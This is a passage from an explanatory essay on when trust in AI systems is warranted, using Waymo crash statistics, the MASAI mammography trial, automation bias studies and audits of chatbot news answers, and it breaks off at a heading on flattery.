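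The results for single cities are less settled. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes, and IIHS did not adjust for Waymo driving more in the busier parts of town, where people crash more. How much safer Waymo is in San Francisco depends partly on whether that adjustment is right.

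### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−*rn*)

To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need it to drive so many miles without a death that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting the formula to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*, or about 3 / *r*. If *r* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death.

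Each death raises the requirement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes, because the bell curve that earlier studies used is inaccurate for such small numbers. Exact limits for small counts give these distances:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
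| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the first row, but its cars have been in three fatal collisions, though nobody has blamed Waymo for any of them. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes all three. In two, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against a Waymo.

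It is hard to decide whether to count these deaths. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so counting every fatal collision involving a Waymo is too harsh on Waymo. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused is fairer, but some deaths in the national figure were not any driver's fault. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. The website Driverless Future adds that the right unit is the crash, since one crash can kill several people. On its figures, that change alone would raise the mileage in the first row to about 300 million.

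Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a separate claim about deaths, and this seems right. It drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach 711 million miles in the autumn of 2028, which would be enough to support such a claim if no one else died in a collision with one of its cars before then.

It takes even longer to prove a small improvement. If a fleet really causes 20% fewer deaths, the expected shortfall after *n* miles is 0.2*rn* deaths, and the typical chance variation is √(0.8*rn*). For the shortfall to be 1.645 times the variation, the usual threshold for 95% confidence in one direction, the fleet must drive

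*n* = 0.8 × 1.645² / (0.2² × *r*)

or about 5 billion miles. Large improvements and common events need much less. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse.

Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but applying the formula shows that the evidence is strong for Los Angeles and weak for Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding them all. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two over 8.6 million miles, and the chance would be 15%.

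Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive enough test miles to prove its cars safe before selling rides. Waymo got most of its miles by carrying passengers, so its first customers had to trust the cars before this evidence existed.

### Objections to the record

Much of the data comes from Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires crash reports and can investigate missing ones, but it does not require companies to report mileage, and even Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figures. Exaggerated mileage is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo would have had to claim more than five times the miles it drove. Insurance claims offer a partial check on the crash counts because people outside the company file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*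 (2026) reports that the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The reduction was still 90% against drivers of recent car models, so newer cars do not explain it.

Waymo's small mileage is a problem for claims about deaths because so few have occurred. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year, The Verge Today reports. That percentage hardly matters, because the precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total, which is why a thousand people are enough for a national poll.

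Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, which could lower their injury count because fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo has a good reply, which is that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The concern that Waymo's record reflects favourable conditions is harder to dismiss. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same places, which largely deals with the worry that it chose easy streets. But the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes no significant snow because none of the five areas gets much. Waymo plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026. Its record is not evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a snowstorm there because, as Jacovi and Miller explain, a system can keep a contract in one context and fail to keep it in another.

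The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software, and the current version may be better or worse than their average. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average reflects fairly recent software. Waymo says it tests every release against set criteria and makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to deploy.

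*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message from a safety researcher to a specialist mailing list, argues that mileage should be added to this kind of earlier evidence, since companies already know something about a car before they put it on the road. Suppose testing made it 80% likely that a fleet would kill people at a fifth of the human rate, and 20% likely that it would do so at twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the fleet was more dangerous than human drivers would fall from 20% to about 3%. Earlier evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving. But the 80% would come mainly from the company's own tests, so outsiders would have to take it on trust.

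### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one car probably affects many others, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states too.

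This was Waymo's second attempt to fix the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar errors. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually corrects by updating the software. Waymo had resumed freeway rides before the new incidents. In November it issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its cars.

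Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. But most of the violations came after it had said the fix was complete, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Waymo says its cars have had no such citations since March. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

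The miles calculation assumes that deaths happen independently, so faults shared across a fleet undermine it. If a fault showed up only in a rare event, such as a city-wide power cut, and killed ten people once every 300 million miles on average, the fleet's death rate would be three times the human one. Yet the fleet would have a 40% chance of driving 271 million miles without the event happening, and its record until then would look excellent.

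Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one update can correct every car. Waymo finished its update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The repeated errors around school buses and construction zones show that an update does not always work. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not appear in a crash rate. Its published comparison also leaves out freeways.

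### Fear of self-driving cars

In January 2025, AAA, the American motoring association, surveyed more than 1,000 drivers about riding in self-driving vehicles. *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I Magazine, 2025) reports that 61% were afraid, down from 66% a year before. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust such a vehicle rose from 9% to 13%. With samples of this size, the fall in fear could be due to chance, while the rise in trust is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

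Over a longer period, fear has gone up and down without any clear relation to how well the cars drive. The share of people who were afraid rose from 63% in 2018 to 71% in 2019, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, which reports AAA's view that publicised accidents were responsible. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* gives 55% for 2022 and 68% for 2023. Fear was about as common in 2025 as in 2018, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

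AAA's question is poorly suited to showing whether trust has followed trustworthiness, even though the answers suggest it hasn't. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and many drivers may have been thinking of Uber's test car or Tesla's driver-assistance system. At the time of the 2025 survey, Waymo had driven about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of its total by June 2026, so the survey can't show how people have responded to the evidence since.

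News coverage makes the evidence harder to follow. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A later analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo had put many more cars on the road and that its crash rate per mile was falling. A reader who sees only that crashes have tripled may reasonably conclude that the cars are getting worse.

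### What a ride can teach

AAA's Greg Brannon has argued that hands-on experience would help ease people's fears (Insurance Journal, 2019). AAA has some indirect evidence for this. In an early survey, drivers whose own cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely than others to trust the technology, according to Automotive Fleet. But people who like new technology are more likely to buy such features, and a car that helps its driver is very different from a car that has no driver. A fair test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare their trust with that of people who got no offer.

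Even if riding does increase trust, the added trust may not be warranted. Suppose someone takes 500 five-mile rides without an injury. She would have a 91% chance of such a record even if Waymo were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, with 37.7 injury crashes per million miles. She can learn from her rides whether the car brakes smoothly and stops at red lights, which is useful, but almost nothing about how often it injures people. If her trust comes from those rides alone, she is like Tom, who judged his assistant by its tone. She may be right to trust Waymo, but she would probably not notice if a new version doubled the risk.

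A frightening ride can mislead passengers in the other direction, toward too little trust. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and he told CBS News he thought he was going to die. The defect was real, and Waymo soon recalled its cars to fix it. But he could not tell from one ride how common the defect was, or whether Waymo was more dangerous than a human driver on ordinary streets.

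### Whether the wary are wrong

Someone in Phoenix who takes a human-driven taxi because she thinks a Waymo is more likely to injure somebody is probably mistaken, though her choice adds little risk on any one trip. Over five miles, the chance of an injury crash is about 1.9 in 100,000 at the average human rate and 0.3 in 100,000 at Waymo's. The benefits of switching become large only over millions of trips, and many of those benefits go to pedestrians and people in other cars.

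Professional drivers could be safer than average, so they would be a better comparison for a taxi passenger. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Over about a million miles, Waymo's cars crashed slightly less often than the human drivers. Cars from its rival Cruise, which later shut down after one of them dragged a pedestrian, crashed much more often.

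The contrast with Cruise makes general distrust of "self-driving vehicles" easier to defend. Waymo's record supports trust only in Waymo, and only on city streets in places like those where it has already driven. IIHS notes that no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are expanding. Drivers who tell AAA they wouldn't trust a self-driving vehicle, without knowing which company's car they would get, are responding sensibly to missing evidence. Teoh and colleagues add that their method of reading crash reports one by one cannot keep up as fleets grow. Requiring companies to report their mileage would do more to make trust warranted than another reassuring figure from Waymo.

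Some opposition has little to do with injury rates. After driverless cars killed animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Better crash figures would give residents a reason to vote yes, but even those who accept all of Waymo's numbers could still want a vote, because they share the street with the cars whether or not they ride in them.

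Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He also wants people to judge the cars by millions of miles of data rather than a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about ordinary crashes, since any driver can have one and a video doesn't show how often they happen. But the video of the Waymo trying to pass the Highway Patrol in November, which also went viral, showed behaviour that thousands of cars might have repeated. California acted on that incident and the one in the construction zone before anyone was hurt, though it had no reason to act based on the injury figures.

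## AI in breast cancer screening

Waymo's researchers had to estimate from public records how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, but medical researchers can measure directly how well doctors do without AI, by choosing at random which patients' scans are read with it. The first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening took place in Sweden, where women regularly have mammograms, X-rays that can reveal a cancer before it causes symptoms. In European programmes, two radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, usually read each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Many countries are short of radiologists, so hospitals want AI both to point out cancers and to pick the mammograms that need only one reader.

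### How often a flag is right

The usual measures of such software's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer it leaves unflagged. Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95%, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, the software will flag about 5 of the 6 with cancer (0.90 × 6) and about 50 of the 994 without it (0.05 × 994), so only about one in ten of the women it flags will have cancer.

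If *p* is the share of women who have cancer, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the chance that a flagged woman has cancer is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*))

The chance that a woman flagged by the software has cancer depends heavily on how common cancer is among the women tested. In a clinic for women who have found a lump, perhaps 100 in 1,000 have cancer. The software would flag 90 of them, along with 45 healthy women, so two in three flags would be right. A radiologist who learned in that clinic how far to trust the software would trust its flags far too much in screening, where cancer is much rarer.

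Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the software classifies 95% of the women screened correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.4% correctly. An all-clear deserves much more confidence than a flag. Only about 1 in 1,600 unflagged women has cancer, compared with 1 in 167 of all women screened.

### From test images to patients

Most accuracy figures come from old mammograms for which researchers already know whether the patient had cancer, and the results depend on which mammograms they choose. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that in studies where radiologists read a test set, AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers instead compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in routine screening, the two performed about equally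 well.

Neither comparison shows how the software's output affects a radiologist who sees it. It may help her spot a cancer or lead her to raise a false alarm. Some programmes have measured this by introducing AI and counting the results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But nobody assigned these women at random, so the groups may have differed in age, equipment or radiologists. In a large trial, random assignment keeps such differences small, even those nobody thought to measure.

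### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Its method and first full results are in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly divided 105,934 women at four sites into two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

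In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. The radiologists always made the final decision about whom to recall.

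*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines results from both papers.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
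| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. These results are much stronger evidence than an accuracy score because they come from using the software on ordinary patients. But the trial tested a whole procedure. It had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, and none in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores, the marks or the radiologists' judgement.

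The radiologists often overrode the software. It labelled 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 would have added as many as 400 false positives to the 772, an increase of about half.

Radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as the trial went on. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and gained confidence when tests on recalled women confirmed its findings, though the increase could also be chance. If their explanation is right, the radiologists' trust was partly warranted, because it was based on the software's results. But this feedback is incomplete, because a cancer that both the radiologist and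 the software missed may take years to appear.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have done harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just below that limit.

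News reports made a stronger claim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from *The Lancet*, stated that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the 12% difference non-significant but still supports using AI to help read mammograms. That seems right, because MASAI gives good evidence that radiologists can read far fewer mammograms without missing many more cancers, but not that they will miss fewer.

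Two large random groups should contain about the same number of cancers, yet over two years doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 before the next screening) and 355 in the control group (262 and 93). Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Chance could explain part of this gap. The rest must be cancers that would have appeared later or would never have harmed the woman. Treating harmless cancers is called overtreatment, and it is one of the harms of screening.

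The types of cancer found are partly reassuring. AI did not increase detection of the mildest cancers confined to the milk ducts (3 in each group), and radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while those without it found 6. But of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

Extra diagnoses also inflate sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers found at or between screenings that were found at screening. If the AI group had contained only 355 cancers, and 82 of them had still appeared between screenings, its sensitivity would have been 273 / 355, or 77%, and about half of the apparent gain would have disappeared. The next round of screening should help settle the matter, because fewer advanced cancers should turn up in the AI group if radiologists with AI found dangerous ones early. *Augmentation or erosion?*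 (Sánchez, 2026) points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

The MASAI trial took place in one country and used one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software, and most of its radiologists were experienced. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says getting started takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. She also wants hospitals to monitor results continuously.

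### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

When a system gives wrong advice, doctors often follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what a doctor does next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers attributed to an AI. The suggestion was always right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

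| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Rated correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the other two by the number of right and wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every one. These groups could not tell good advice from bad, a fault that Lee and See called poor resolution.

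The experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals. The suggestions didn't come from an actual AI, far more of them were wrong than with real systems, and mistakes couldn't harm patients. The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms unaided. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Experience seems to make doctors less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though the size of the effect differed between the two studies.

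Radiologists can also be misled when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases, chosen to include many AI errors. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. This error is the more worrying one for a programme like MASAI's, where only one radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score, and she already knows the score.

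MASAI's designers took this influence into account by showing radiologists the score from the start, so that they would be more alert when the risk was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. The tendency to follow AI helps when the scores are accurate, and MASAI's results suggest it did no serious harm overall.

Telling doctors about the problem may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them advice containing deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. The weakness is also not specific to AI, since wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert.

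### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who use AI for long enough may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it to point out growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

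The fall of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. The patients may have differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload could explain the result. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have paid less attention when it was off, which they could correct much faster than a loss of skill.

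If the effect is real, it matters most in clinics that use AI only some of the time. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 points. Suppose a clinic gained that much with AI and lost 6 points without it. To find more adenomas than before, it would have to use AI in at least 29% of colonoscopies with the larger gain, or 41% with the smaller one. These figures come from different hospitals, so the estimates are rough. A better study would give AI to randomly chosen doctors and later test everyone without it.

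### When a doctor improves on the software

A doctor and an AI together don't always do better than either alone, though people often assume they do. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on humans working with AI, in medicine and elsewhere, and found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

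Simple arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *u* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overrules, and *v* the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. The pair is right more often than the AI alone only if

*v* / *u* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a radiologist improves on its accuracy only if she corrects its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she changes its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, that ratio must be above 49. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the ratio had to be above 2.3. Very experienced radiologists achieved 2.6, but inexperienced ones achieved only about 1.

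The formula counts all errors equally, so a doctor who causes several false alarms for each additional cancer she catches may lower the pair's accuracy and still be well worth including.

Newer trials give mixed results, partly because they test different things. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, and the AI helped. But it did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show that the combination beats both. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, did test the AI alone. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the chatbot GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access had better advice available and made little use of it, though nobody measured why. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis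 takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but a better one would make the doctor's task harder by raising the ratio she has to reach.

Keeping a human involved therefore reduces errors only if the human can recognise them, has the time to look and is willing to disagree. It also matters that the human judges independently of the software. If a radiologist and the software each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but if she clears everything the software clears, they miss at least 20%. In practice some cancers are hard for both, so even if she were fully independent, together they would miss more than 4%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study that protected this independence by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists. A high AI score sent the mammogram to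 a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had seen anything. This takes more work than MASAI's procedure because two people still read every mammogram.

Even the best doctor cannot detect some AI failures, because she sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had tested it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been involved throughout, but finding these failures required counting errors across many patients.

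### Why patients want a doctor

In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent chose AI and a human together, 14% only a human, and 3% only AI. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac saw this as another sign that the public lacks trust in AI.

But people can choose the combination without doubting the proof. Respondents were told to assume that AI was more accurate than a human, but not that it was more accurate than AI and a human together. They could reasonably expect two readers to do better than one, and Swedish screening relied on two long before it had AI. The evidence on combinations shows that this expectation is often wrong, but few patients are likely to know that. The 14% who wanted only a human are harder to explain this way, because they would be giving up accuracy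 they were told to assume.

Quinnipiac reported no reasons for these answers, but several possible reasons don't depend on being mistaken about accuracy. One is that a licensed doctor has to answer for her decision, whereas blame for a program's error may be spread among its developer, the hospital and the person using it. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

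Patients may also want someone who can explain a result, ask what matters to them and change the plan accordingly. A woman with a small, slow-growing cancer has to decide how much treatment she wants, and she cannot decide that from a better reading of the scan alone. Others may simply want to hear a cancer diagnosis from a person.

A patient can also accept that AI is more accurate on average but doubt that it is for people like her. MASAI, for example, did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the software works equally well for every group. The doubt is legitimate, but her doctor may be unable to resolve it, since a doctor can't see a pattern across thousands of patients either. Separate results for each group would answer it better.

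Women's behaviour in the MASAI trial is compatible with what Americans told Quinnipiac. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part, but this does not show that the rest trusted the AI. Their invitations mentioned the study, but they were included unless they opted out, and the examination felt the same whether or not AI was used. Most probably relied on the screening programme to choose its tools well. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final paper, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing staff with AI.

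## Chatbots as sources of facts and advice

A radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan herself, and her hospital can track the software's results over thousands of patients. People who ask a chatbot a question usually have neither safeguard. They ask because they don't know the answer, so they judge the reply largely by how it reads, and a wrong reply can be as well written as a correct one.

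### Journalists grade the news answers

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. Audiences had asked these questions, which included how Trump had calculated his tariffs. The journalists rated 2,709 answers on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing and context.

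In the audit, 45% of the answers had a significant fault, which BBC/EBU define in a toolkit based on the audit as one that could materially mislead the user.

| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant fault in sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the total considerably, as the other three average about 34%. Only 20% of the answers had a significant fault in accuracy, so the 45% figure does not mean that nearly half were false. Many of the other faulty answers cited sources that did not support them. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio show as fact, and its link led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

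The audit may have been harsh. The journalists were grading products that compete with their employers for readers. They had also asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it gave the assistants another way to make mistakes. Nobody graded human-written news by the same criteria, so the audit can't show that a reader would do better with a newspaper.

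These objections don't explain why the assistants did so much worse on some questions than on others. 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant fault other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and disputed claims, so users have reason to trust them more on settled facts than on breaking news.

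The assistants may be improving. In a BBC audit published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant faults, and in the second round BBC journalists found them in 37%. But the 37% would have a margin of error of nearly nine points, because 30 questions to four assistants make only 120 answers, and the second round was the first to use free versions. The second-round results describe assistants from mid-2025. When they were published, EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

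In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Americans seem warier. About a fifth told Quinnipiac they could trust AI's information most of the time. Complete trust in summaries doesn't strictly contradict the audit, because summarising a text is easier than answering questions about the news, but extending that trust to news answers would be a mistake.

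### What users infer from the wording

Researchers can use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible words to calculate its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Users normally don't see this number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared it with how confident users were in the answer after reading the model's explanation.

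In the first experiment, 122 Americans saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

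People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, and the difficulty of the questions does less to explain this. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while users' confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal numbers therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations mostly left it out.

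In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People had less confidence in answers that sounded unsure.

They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one more confidence 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence that came from length was unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's causal test, because it rose when the researchers made the explanation longer and left the answer unchanged.

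### Flattery raises trust

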